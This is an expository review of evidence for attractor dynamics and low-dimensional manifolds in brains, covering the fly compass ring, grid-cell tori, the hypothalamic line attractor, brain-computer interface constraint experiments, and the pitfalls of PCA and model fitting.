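In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), Kim, Rouault and colleagues held flies by the head as the flies flew in a virtual arena that turned in response to their wingbeats. The branches of the fly's compass neurons are arranged by heading around a doughnut-shaped structure, so a microscope can show the bump of activity directly. The bump followed the visual scene and persisted in darkness, although in some flies it eventually drifted.

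In 13 flies, the researchers gave the compass neurons a light-sensitive channel and stimulated one of eight places on the ring for about a second in darkness. A new bump of activity grew there and the old one disappeared. When the stimulation stopped, the new bump settled at a normal size and either stayed in place for several seconds or slowly drifted away. The shift along the ring of stable states lasted, but the excess activity, which had pushed the network off that ring, disappeared. The experiment also shows that the compass neurons do more than copy a heading held elsewhere.

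A simpler circuit, in which separate groups of neurons compete until only one stays active, could also keep a single bump. In such a circuit the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away, but in the flies it drifted gradually round the ring. Kim and colleagues also found that making the bump jump to a second stimulated spot took about the same laser power whether the jump was 90 or 180 degrees. This result fitted a model with narrow excitation and flat, long-range inhibition better than one in which excitation and inhibition both varied smoothly around the whole ring.

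One part of the theory failed in this setting. In darkness, the bump did not follow the turns that the tethered flies tried to make, perhaps because tethering removes the normal feedback from turning. The bump does follow turns in walking flies. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* adds evidence that the bump guides behaviour. Briefly stimulating PEN1 neurons made the bump jump, and the fly typically turned soon afterwards in the direction that moved the bump back. In 40 per cent of trials, the turn returned the bump to its initial position.

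Theorists proposed ring attractors decades before anyone could check the wiring. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the fly's circuit has both the structural and the functional connectivity of a ring attractor. Kim and colleagues had inferred the pattern of excitation and inhibition from the bump's movements, so the anatomy is a separate check on the theory.

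### A ring and a torus that persist in sleep

Mammals also have head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way. Their joint activity lies on a ring. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* notes that either periodic inputs or the network itself could produce this ring. Sleep helps distinguish these explanations because it removes most outside input. In 2019, Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues compared the ring in waking and sleeping animals. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* describes the head-direction system in REM sleep as cut off from the outside world but still representing a drifting heading.

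Grid cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex, allow a stricter test. Each cell fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules, and within a module every cell has the same lattice, shifted by a different amount. The module's activity therefore repeats each time the animal moves by one lattice spacing, so a single rhombus-shaped tile of floor covers all its distinct states. Leaving the tile on one side is the same as entering it on the opposite side. Joining both pairs of opposite sides makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

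A few dozen cells are enough to show a ring, but a torus is two-dimensional and needs more. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 units in three rats and identified six modules, with 66 to 189 grid cells each. They reduced each module's activity to its top six principal components and used persistent cohomology to look for holes in the resulting cloud of points. This method grows a ball around each point. Holes appear as the balls merge and disappear as the balls fill them. Holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes reflect the cloud's overall shape. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops and one hollow interior. All six modules had these features while the rats explored an open arena, and each feature lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

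The torus persisted when the rats ran on a wagon-wheel track, where the lattices of single cells were distorted. It also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module that lacked a torus in both kinds of sleep had only 72 cells, which may have been too few to detect one. Where the torus persisted, the cells kept their places on it. The correlation between a cell's map on the torus in the arena and its map in sleep averaged at least 0.8, compared with 0.01 in shuffled data. If each cell built its lattice separately from spatial inputs, we would not expect these relationships to persist in sleep.

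*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found the torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel. Their movement had only one dimension, so it could not have supplied both dimensions of the torus. But the topological result depends on more than the connections between cells. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) used real data and a simple model and found that rhythms in neural activity play a key role in whether the torus appears.

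*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes more recent evidence about connections. Connectivity estimated from the relative timing of spikes matches the displaced connections that would shift a bump across the torus. The paper also reviews an experiment that removed a receptor from a group of brain regions including the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells, and it impaired path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. The experiment shows that path integration depends on grid cells, but it does not test the attractor, because it damaged the circuit instead of moving its state and watching whether the state returned.

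### Pushing activity along a line

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) first reported the hypothalamic line attractor in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*. They found it by fitting a switching linear dynamical system, a model in which activity follows one of several linear rules and switches between them. Position along the line tracked the intensity of an aggressive encounter. But a line in a fitted model could instead reflect slowly changing input from another area.

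To find out, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, 2024) needed to stimulate chosen cells, which required holding the mouse's head still. A mouse held this way cannot fight, but it can watch other mice fight, which produces similar activity. About 70 per cent of the neurons that contributed to the line did so during both fighting and watching. They fitted the model while a mouse watched, removed the other mice, and then used light to activate the five neurons that contributed most to the line.

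Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses. In eight mice, activity along the line rose with each pulse and decayed slowly, so their effects added up. Activating five neurons that contributed to a faster dimension, off the line, had only a brief effect. When the researchers moved the state along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to its new position on the line. Activity that was simply fading would have returned to the baseline instead.

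Some of this effect could be trivial, since the stimulated cells count towards the measured position. But the pulses also added up in the other cells on the line, even after the researchers excluded all cells within 50 micrometres of a target. When they stimulated single neurons, 36 per cent of the tested pairs of line neurons showed a stronger effect than any line neuron had on a neuron off the line. Across eight mice, the strength of these effects accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how slowly activity decayed along the line.

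This line attractor is only approximate. Its measured time constants were roughly 50 to 200 seconds, so between 67 and 90 per cent of a displacement would remain after a 20-second gap. The effect of repeated pulses levelled off after the third, which Vinograd and colleagues attribute to the line's limited length. Leakage would also contribute. With a time constant of 50 seconds, equal pulses of size 1 given 20 seconds apart would leave successive gains of only 0.67, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. The stimulation caused no obvious change in the behaviour of the restrained mice, so the experiment tests the attractor but does not show that it makes a mouse aggressive.

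The results suggest how line attractors could avoid the fine tuning they usually need. If activity in a single cell decays in 20 milliseconds, a memory of 100 seconds requires feedback at 0.9998 of the strength that would cancel decay exactly. If it decays in 20 seconds, 0.8 is enough. Vinograd and colleagues' simulations reproduced the measured persistence of activity and density of connections only when they combined slow transmission, lasting about 20 seconds, with fast inhibition. They suggest that the slow transmission comes from chemical signals such as neuropeptides.

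*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar line attractor in female mice. When researchers briefly inhibited the network in freely moving animals, activity left the line and then returned to the nearest fixed point on it. A model fitted only to undisturbed activity predicted the path back.

In 2019, Inagaki and colleagues studied discrete rather than continuous attractors in frontal cortex. Discrete attractors are separate stable points, like the eight memories of the three-bit network. They can hold a choice between actions but not a graded quantity, and the effect of a small push in any direction should decay. Vinograd and colleagues list the motor-planning area of frontal cortex among the few places where researchers had already pushed activity off an attractor. They write that nobody before them had perturbed single neurons in a continuous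 attractor in a living mammal. The continuous attractors compare as follows.

| Attractor | Persists without input | Push off it decays | Push along it lasts | Connections fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly heading ring | Yes, with some drift | Yes | Yes, with some drift | Yes, in both wiring and function |
| Mammalian head-direction ring | Yes, in REM sleep | No direct test by 2024 | No direct test by 2024 | Not yet measured |
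| Grid-cell torus | Yes, in most modules during sleep | No direct test by 2024 | No direct test by 2024 | Partly, from spike timing |
| Mouse hypothalamic line | Yes, with slow decay | Yes, in both sexes | Yes, in males, with slow decay | Partly, from stimulating single cells |

### Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Research on grid cells also produced one of the field's clearest overstatements. Several groups trained recurrent networks on path integration and found units with hexagonal firing patterns. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues report as a main finding that such networks develop grid cells when their firing rates cannot be negative. If that were generally true, the task would explain why the brain has grid cells.

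In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks with varied designs. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network counted if just one of its units scored high enough.

Whether grids appeared depended on the output the networks were trained to produce. Networks trained to give coordinates did not develop grids. Neither did networks trained to reproduce simulated place cells whose firing fell off around a single location as a simple bell curve. Grids appeared when each simulated place cell also had a ring of inhibition around its preferred location, and then only for particular settings. Real place cells do not show this ring. When researchers gave the simulated cells multiple firing areas of varied sizes, like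 those of real place cells, the networks still tracked position but did not develop grids.

A little Fourier analysis explains why. Suppose the outputs for two places a distance d apart have the correlation

f(d) = e^(−d²/2) − ½e^(−d²/8)

which is a narrow bell curve minus a wider one. Apart from a constant factor, its strength at spatial frequency k is e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²). This is zero at k = 0 and greatest at k ≈ 0.96, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats every 6.5 units of distance. Training amplifies the strongest frequency, so it favours units with that spacing. For the narrow bell curve alone, the strongest frequency is k = 0, which has no repeating pattern. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. This fits what Schaeffer and colleagues found: the width chosen for the simulated place cells set the spacing of the grids, and almost every network produced only one module, whereas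 an animal has several.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, answered that these results did not contradict their theory, since grid cells emerged robustly where it predicted them and nowhere else. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but a weaker claim than the one about path integration. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that the theory describes the chosen outputs, and that networks with no velocity signal can develop grids when trained to produce those outputs. They also found that many networks failed to develop grids even when their settings met the theory's conditions.

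In their one other apparent success, the trained networks' activity predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found that networks whose activity had more dimensions made better predictions. They conjectured that this gives a linear fit more patterns of activity to combine, so a high score may reveal little about a shared mechanism. Other groups found the same relationship between dimensions and prediction in models of vision and hearing.

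In their review, Dorrell and Whittington still treat path integration as one of several conditions necessary for a model to develop multiple modules of grid cells. They think the model must also encode position precisely enough for a nonlinear readout and keep its firing rates low and non-negative. They don't regard sensitivity to settings as fatal, since the brain could use the right ones, but they consider the unrealistic place cells a serious problem.

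Hand-built attractor models have a better record of prediction. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete credit them with predicting, before experiments confirmed it, that grid cells would keep their relationships to one another across environments and in sleep. Fiete helped to develop one of these models and so has a stake in the comparison, but the sleep recordings support it. One model that predated the discovery of grid cells correctly predicted that cells would fire in a repeating lattice, but wrongly predicted that the lattice would be square.

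## Low-dimensional manifolds and what brain-computer interfaces showed about them

The joint activity of up to 189 grid cells lies on a torus, a two-dimensional surface. The manifold hypothesis extends this idea to much of the brain, proposing that a large population of neurons uses only a small set of joint patterns, so its state stays near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. The prefrontal and motor studies relied on a similar idea when they reduced hundreds of neurons to 12 or six principal components before looking for selection or rotation. Researchers still dispute whether this reduction reveals how the circuit works or only simplifies the data.

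### A summary of the data or a limit on the circuit

Suppose one neuron's firing rate always equals the sum of two other neurons' rates. The three rates then stay on a plane, so two numbers describe them completely. Any correlation between neurons has a weaker effect of the same kind, so we should expect to find fewer dimensions than neurons.

*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) separates two claims about such findings. The weak principle is that reducing dimensions is a convenient way to summarise a recording and remove noise. The strong principle is that the circuit is itself low-dimensional, and is built from many neurons because single neurons and synapses are unreliable. Under the strong principle, a single neuron's tuning is a by-product of its part in the population's trajectory.

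A plot of principal components is consistent with both claims, and the experiment itself can keep the number of dimensions low. For example, at any moment, the average responses to eight reach targets differ from their mean in at most seven dimensions, however many neurons the researcher records. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* mentions simple experimental designs and structured wiring as possible reasons for low-dimensional activity.

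Intervening on neurons can help distinguish the two principles. Humphries describes an experiment on the leech in which researchers first altered the activity of neurons that fired very differently during swimming and crawling. This did not affect which behaviour followed. They then altered a neuron that contributed most to separating the low-dimensional trajectories of the two behaviours. Inhibiting it biased the leech's nervous system towards swimming, and exciting it favoured crawling. But Humphries warns that stimulating neurons can also change activity elsewhere, so even this kind of result is not conclusive.

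### Counting dimensions

A common measure of dimension is the participation ratio:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one principal component, and the participation ratio counts the components, giving weaker ones less weight. For variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 30, so the ratio is 10²/30, or about 3.3. Four equal variances would give 4, and a single component with all the variance would give 1.

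One number can't describe the whole shape of the activity. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues compare variances of 7, 7 and 1, which describe something like a thick disc, with variances of 9, 3 and 3, which describe something like a cigar. Both have a participation ratio of 225/99, or about 2.3.

Another common measure is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, such as 80 or 90 per cent. Any such count also depends on how finely the researcher divides time into bins. With shorter bins, neurons must fire closer together in time to count as correlated, so the number of dimensions is usually higher. Humphries showed this with 95 sea slug neurons, whose activity needed fewer dimensions as the bins grew longer.

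### New rules for moving a cursor

A brain-computer interface converts recorded neural activity into the movement of a cursor. The experimenter chooses the formula for this conversion and so decides which patterns of activity will succeed.

An example with two neurons shows how this can test the strong principle. Suppose the neurons always rise and fall together, so r₁ = r₂, and the cursor moves at velocity r₁ + r₂. If the experimenter changes the formula to −(r₁ + r₂), the animal can succeed with its old patterns by using each for the opposite movement. If the formula becomes r₁ − r₂, every old pattern gives a velocity of zero, so the cursor will not move until the animal makes the two neurons fire differently.

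In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on two monkeys. They recorded 85 to 91 units in motor cortex while the monkeys moved a cursor to eight targets. Each day began with a mapping that felt natural to the monkey. The computer reduced the units' activity to ten factors, using a relative of PCA that separates shared variation from each unit's own noise, then converted them into a cursor velocity. Sadtler and colleagues call the ten-dimensional space of these factors the intrinsic manifold.

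The experimenters changed the mapping in two ways. A within-manifold change shuffled the ten factors before the computer converted them into velocity, so the monkey could succeed using its existing patterns for different movements. An outside-manifold change shuffled the units before the computer calculated the factors, so the monkey needed new combinations of activity. Of the two monkeys, J had 600 trials with each new mapping and L had 400.

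Both kinds of change disrupted control at first. The monkeys then recovered much of their performance under within-manifold mappings but continued to perform poorly under outside-manifold ones. The data included 28 within-manifold and 39 outside-manifold sessions for monkey J, and 14 and 15 for monkey L. The difference was significant in each monkey, with p-values below 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, respectively.

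When the natural mapping came back, performance dipped briefly after within-manifold sessions but not after outside-manifold ones. Such a dip usually indicates that an animal has learned something it now has to undo.

The outside-manifold mappings could have been harder to learn for some other reason. Sadtler and colleagues therefore chose mappings of both kinds that caused equal initial disruption, lay at similar angles to the natural mapping, and required similar changes in the tuning of single units. The monkeys barely moved their hands in either condition. For monkey J, however, the outside-manifold changes shuffled an average of 39 units, which gave the monkey a larger space to search than the within-manifold changes did. For monkey L, the researchers shuffled groups of units so that both kinds of change had the same number of possible arrangements, 10! or about 3.6 million. Monkey L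 still learned the within-manifold mappings better.

The experiment does not depend on the manifold having exactly ten dimensions. The best estimate of the number of dimensions ranged from 4 to 16 across days and averaged 9.8, and a ten-dimensional model was nearly as good as the best one on most days. Sadtler and colleagues made no claim about the "true" dimension of motor cortex, which they thought probably depends on the animal's behaviour and perhaps its skill.

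Their result is much better evidence for a constraint than a plot of principal components, because the monkeys did not produce new patterns even though doing so would have earned them more rewards. But the constraint may last only hours. Sadtler and colleagues suggested that learning outside the manifold might need several days of practice, during which the manifold could expand or rotate.

Golub and colleagues later examined how the monkeys learned the within-manifold mappings. Humphries reports that the monkeys used the same set of activity patterns before and after learning, but linked them to new movements. He infers that learning changed the inputs to the recorded neurons. He also notes that the experiments test learning through an artificial interface, and that showing the same limit on natural learning would be more compelling.

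### The same patterns in reverse order

A manifold is a set of states and doesn't restrict the order in which activity visits them. A flow field restricts that order because it gives each state one direction of movement. For example, if activity follows dx/dt = Mx, retracing its path backwards requires dx/dt = −Mx. Unless the circuit's wiring changes, an input would have to supply the difference, −2Mx, at every moment.

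Oby and colleagues (2025) tested whether animals could make such a change. According to Pecchia's *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, they used a brain-computer interface to challenge animals to alter the natural time course of activity in motor cortex, such as by producing a natural sequence in reverse. The animals could see on a screen how to alter the sequence and were offered a reward for doing so, but they could not do it. Byron Yu, one of the researchers, described the sequences as "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale".

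This is direct evidence for the dynamical view of motor cortex. Reversing a sequence requires only the same patterns in a new order, so a population that could move freely between the states on its manifold should be able to do it. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, suggests that the time course of activity may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes.

But the result does not show where the constraint lies. The mouse experiments showed that motor cortex depends on continuous input, so an animal might fail because motor cortex resists the change or because other areas cannot supply the input needed for it. As with Sadtler and colleagues' experiment, the outcome might also be different after days or weeks of practice.

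### Recording more neurons

The interface experiments studied about ten dimensions in the activity of roughly 90 units, but Humphries estimates that a macaque's primary motor cortex contains about 50 million neurons. In recordings of larger populations, researchers have often found many more dimensions.

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex while the mice viewed 2,800 natural images. The variance of the nth principal component of the neural activity fell roughly as 1/n. Natural images also have a power law, but the neural power law persisted after the researchers removed the one in the images. They point out that activity encodes information most efficiently when it has many uncorrelated dimensions, but is more robust when it has fewer, correlated ones.

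When the variances decline this slowly, the estimated dimensionality depends heavily on the measure. If 2,800 variances followed 1/n exactly, the participation ratio would be about 44, but reaching 80 per cent of the variance would take about 510 components. The small variances are also hard to estimate. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* describes major statistical problems in measuring the geometry of noisy responses, particularly when there are more neurons than trials. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar power law in macaques, but from only 166 neurons.

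Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that the number of dimensions kept growing as they included more neurons. Half the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to behaviour, which helps to explain why smaller recordings had found so few. More than 90 per cent of the dimensions had no link to the animals' spontaneous movements or to sensory input, according to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*. The researchers could distinguish the signals in these dimensions from noise but did not know what they were for.

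Wang and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They imaged the whole brains of larval zebrafish and divided each brain into about 2,000 small regions, which probably contained several neurons each. The participation ratio levelled off as they included more regions.

A simple case shows why it does. Suppose N neurons all have a variance of 1, and the average squared correlation between pairs is c². The participation ratio is then

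N / (1 + (N − 1)c²)

If c² is 0.01, this gives about 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000. It cannot exceed 1/c², which is 100. The number of components that carry some reliable signal could keep growing, because weak components hardly affect the ratio. The findings in zebrafish and mice are therefore compatible, and *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* points to differences in method between them.

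Humphries had proposed this kind of scaling as a test between the two principles. If the number of dimensions levels off as more neurons are recorded, that favours the strong principle, and if it keeps growing, that favours the weak one. The formula shows that the participation ratio is a poor measure for this test, because it levels off whenever correlations do not fade as the population grows, even if the circuit prevents no pattern of activity.

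### Curved surfaces and their many dimensions

PCA fits flat spaces, so it can overstate the dimension of a curved surface. A potato crisp is a two-dimensional surface (its intrinsic dimension) that curves through three dimensions (its embedding dimension). PCA measures the embedding dimension, so a high count from PCA is weak evidence against the strong principle.

The gap can be unlimited. *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent network in which this holds exactly. The network's hidden state has two variables, moves around a circle, and determines the total input to every neuron. Each neuron has a preferred angle, and it fires at a fixed rate while the hidden state is within 90 degrees of that angle and is silent otherwise.

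As the network grows, the variances of its principal components approach the proportions 1, 1, 1/9, 1/9, 1/25, 1/25 and so on, never reaching zero. The activity then has one dimension if we count position around the circle, two if we count the hidden variables, exactly three by the participation ratio, and infinitely many if we count every component.

The process can also be hard to reverse. Schmutz and colleagues conjectured, and checked in simulations, that the nth variance falls as 1/n^α with

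α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1)

where d is the number of hidden variables and p describes how sharply neurons switch on. The value of α for natural images in mouse visual cortex was about 1.04. That fits 26 hidden variables if neurons switch on abruptly (p = 0), or 76 if their firing rises in proportion to their input above a threshold (p = 1). The decline in variance cannot tell us the number of hidden variables unless we also know how the neurons respond.

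To estimate that number, Schmutz and colleagues trained a model to predict the activity of 1,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex from 500 others. The model passed all the information through a small set of hidden variables, then applied a simple nonlinear response for each predicted neuron. To reach 95 per cent of the variance that could be explained, it needed about 5.5 variables for moving stripes, 7 for activity without a stimulus, and 94 for natural images. An equivalent linear model needed about 14, 7.5 and 48. It needed fewer for natural images only because it explained less of the activity overall.

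Curvature therefore explains much of the apparent complexity of responses to stripes, but very little of the complexity of activity without a stimulus, where the two models nearly agree. The estimate of 7 is far below the thousands of dimensions that Manley and colleagues found in spontaneously behaving mice, but Schmutz and colleagues used much smaller groups of highly responsive neurons and did not try to account for every weak component. Their results also do not rule out a simpler model for natural images, because this kind of model is difficult to train on limited data.

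*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) also argues that a computation with few variables can produce activity with many dimensions. In its theory, recording thousands of neurons may be enough to read out the current values of those variables, but predicting how activity will change over several seconds may require recording millions. A small recording could therefore show what a circuit represents but not the rule that governs how its activity changes.

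### When a subspace counts as a manifold

Defenders of manifolds have responded partly by tightening the definition. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) use "subspace" for any flat space that an analysis such as PCA finds. They reserve "manifold" for cases that also meet three conditions. The shape must recur across sessions, animals or separate parts of the data, it must have curvature or an overall form that a flat projection misses, and it must demonstrably constrain the population's activity. They draw on earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Perich and colleagues.

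On this definition, the number of principal components can neither establish nor refute a manifold. The grid-cell torus is a good candidate, since its shape recurs across modules and mostly persists in sleep. The intrinsic manifold of Sadtler and colleagues fits the definition less well. It has some of the best causal evidence of a constraint, but the researchers estimated it afresh each day as a flat space, so it is closer to a subspace.

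A manifold in this sense need not be an attractor, because Bayones and colleagues also include shapes that activity inherits from whatever it represents. Researchers used sleep recordings to test whether the head-direction ring and the grid-cell torus were inherited in this way.

The stricter definition makes the hypothesis easier to defend but narrows its scope, because each manifold now needs its own evidence. Humphries points out that simple recurrent networks can reproduce low-dimensional activity without cortex's many types of neuron or the computations within single neurons, so the strong principle still does not explain why brains have either.

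He concludes that the brain probably uses both kinds of activity. The best evidence for truly low-dimensional systems comes from circuits that control simple movements or track simple quantities such as heading. He expects many dimensions in vision, which has to represent far more. The mouse's primary visual cortex has roughly half a million neurons, so even a hundredfold reduction would leave about 5,000 dimensions.

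## Trying the methods on known systems and on random data

The argument over dimensions has lasted partly because nobody knows the true mechanism of a piece of cortex, so nobody can check an analysis against it. Researchers can instead test the same methods on a system they already understand, such as a computer chip or a simulated circuit, or on random data, which contain no mechanism. In both kinds of test, the methods have produced convincing but wrong results.

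### Neuroscience methods on a video-game chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in Atari's early game console. Another team had already photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which made it possible to simulate the chip running real games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulation booted Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the three games as behaviours and each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, then applied standard neuroscience methods.

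| Method | What it returned | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the rest stopped only some | Transistors perform simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples examined were not directly related to brightness |
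| Correlations | Weak between pairs, strong across large groups | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Some correct links between regions, but in Pitfall no effect of the accumulator on the registers | The accumulator does affect the registers |
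| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The last result is the closest to the state-space studies. Neuroscientists often find that a component tracks an experimental variable, and they usually take this as a sign that the brain uses that variable. On the chip, the components did track the clock and the read-write signal, but someone who knew only about those signals could not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

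A chip differs from a brain in ways that weaken the comparison, as Jonas and Kording largely acknowledge. Brains are noisy, redundant and massively parallel, a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and evolution works differently from a small team of engineers. Jonas and Kording also recorded only the start-up of each game, which left out much of what the chip can do, and their linear method could not capture nonlinear relationships between transistors. They argue that the chip should still be the easier case, because it is small and deterministic and they could record and alter every part of it.

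The objection is correct that a method that fails on a chip might still work on cortex, where large groups of neurons may share a task in a way that transistors do not. The study therefore doesn't show that these methods fail on brains. But its false positives are harder to dismiss. The chip produced a clean tuning curve that was misleading, so a clean tuning curve in a brain needs further support. Jonas and Kording also did not try the methods with the best record in earlier cases, which are searching for fixed points and pushing a system's joint state in a chosen direction to see whether it returns.

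### Recording only part of a circuit

A simulated neural circuit is a fairer test, since its units behave more like neurons and the researcher still knows its mechanism. In 2024, Qian and colleagues recorded some of the units in such circuits and trained recurrent networks to reproduce the recordings. The trained networks matched the activity of the recorded units but could have the wrong mechanism, including attractors that the original circuit lacked.

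For example, suppose ten neurons stand in a row. At each time step, every neuron passes all its activity to the next one, and the last neuron's activity leaves the row. The activity of an eleventh neuron, y, is the sum of the ten neurons' activity one step earlier. If a pulse of size a enters the first neuron, it travels down the row, and y stays at a for ten steps before dropping to zero. All the eigenvalues of this network are 0, so it has no slow mode and no attractor except silence.

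Now suppose a researcher records only y, and stops before the ten steps are over. The recording is a flat line whose height depends on the size of the pulse. The simplest rule that fits is

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ

which has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and is a perfect line attractor. Testing the rule on new trials does not help, because it predicts them perfectly too. Recording for longer would expose the mistake, and so would a push. If the researcher raises y directly, the real neuron returns to its previous level at the next step, while the fitted rule keeps the change for ever.

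The fit goes wrong because y's future also depends on the ten unrecorded neurons, so a model that contains only y has to represent their effect as part of y's own dynamics. The same doubt applies to the network whose fixed points formed a grid, which researchers trained to reproduce the activity of individual neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex. Matching each recorded neuron is a demanding test, but it leaves out nearly all the neurons that send those cells input.

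*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes the same mistake and a remedy in a simulated zebrafish. In the true circuit, one population of neurons depends on structured input from another. An unconstrained model largely missed these connections and relied instead on spurious recurrent dynamics within the receiving population. The researchers gave a second model a list of which connections existed between the populations, but not their strengths, and it recovered the pattern of signs and strengths. They then forced both models into a saturated state and watched them relax. The unconstrained model oscillated when it should not have and decayed at the wrong rate, while the second model closely followed the true circuit. A wiring diagram can therefore rule out some false mechanisms even without connection strengths.

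Recording more neurons also helps, but with very few neurons it may be impossible to recover the hidden dynamics accurately. Dinc and colleagues considered an idealised case in which the researcher knows the true equations and exactly how each recorded neuron relates to the hidden variables. Even then, hidden dynamics rebuilt from a very small sample of neurons can differ greatly from the true ones. A real experimenter would also have to estimate those relationships from the recordings.

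### What good predictions leave open

This problem led Versteeg and colleagues to build the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* by 2025. It provides artificial recordings from networks trained on tasks, including the three-bit memory, so that researchers can compare the dynamics a model infers with the dynamics that produced the data. Earlier tests often used standard chaotic systems, which have known equations but no inputs to process or task to perform. The benchmark scores the inferred dynamics separately from the prediction of activity, because a model can predict activity almost perfectly and still infer the wrong dynamics.

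A model can predict activity accurately but get the dynamics wrong if it has more dimensions than the true system. Suppose the true system has two variables and the model has five. The model can reproduce the activity with two of its variables while the other three evolve by separate rules, adding fixed points or rotations that the true system does not have. These additions would not lower a score based only on predicted activity.

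Recovering the hidden states is a stricter requirement, but it is not enough either. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) uses the classic equations for how a neuron's membrane produces a spike. The researchers trained models on the current entering the cell and the resulting voltage, then checked whether the models had found the hidden states and the rules that govern them. They concluded that recovering the states does not show that a model has found the mechanism. Giving the models additional branches of current made separate fits more alike, but did not show that they had recovered the dynamics. Agreement between fits is therefore weak evidence too, since several fits can share the same mistake.

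### Why a random walk looks like a smooth curve

The systems in all these tests had a real mechanism to find. But PCA also produces an orderly picture from a random walk, whose only mechanism is adding a random step to the last position. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) explains why.

Take n random steps, each of length about 1, in a space with far more than n dimensions. Two random directions in such a space are almost exactly at right angles, so the dot product of any two different steps is close to zero. The position xₜ is the sum of the first t steps, which means that the dot product of two positions just counts the steps they have in common:

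xₛ · xₜ ≈ min(s, t)

This table of dot products does not depend on the individual steps. PCA can work from the table alone, after subtracting the average position, so every long walk has nearly the same components over time.

To find them, it is easier to use the inverse of the table. Apart from its ends, the inverse turns a series z into 2zₜ − zₜ₋₁ − zₜ₊₁. If z is the wave cos(πkt/n), the result is the same wave multiplied by 2(1 − cos(πk/n)). The waves are therefore the components, and the variance of the kth is

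1 / [2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n² / (π²k²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, component k holds 6/(π²k²) of the total variance. The first component holds about 61 per cent, the second 15 per cent and the third 7 per cent. The participation ratio is exactly 2.5, however many dimensions the walk has. A walk that never repeats a direction therefore appears low-dimensional by the measures neuroscientists use to count dimensions.

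The plots are just as misleading. Over the whole walk, the first component completes half a cycle and the second a full one. If the first is cos θ, the second is proportional to cos 2θ, which equals 2cos²θ − 1, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Plotting the second component against the third gives a curve that crosses itself to form a loop, which a reader could mistake for a rotation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched the theory almost perfectly.

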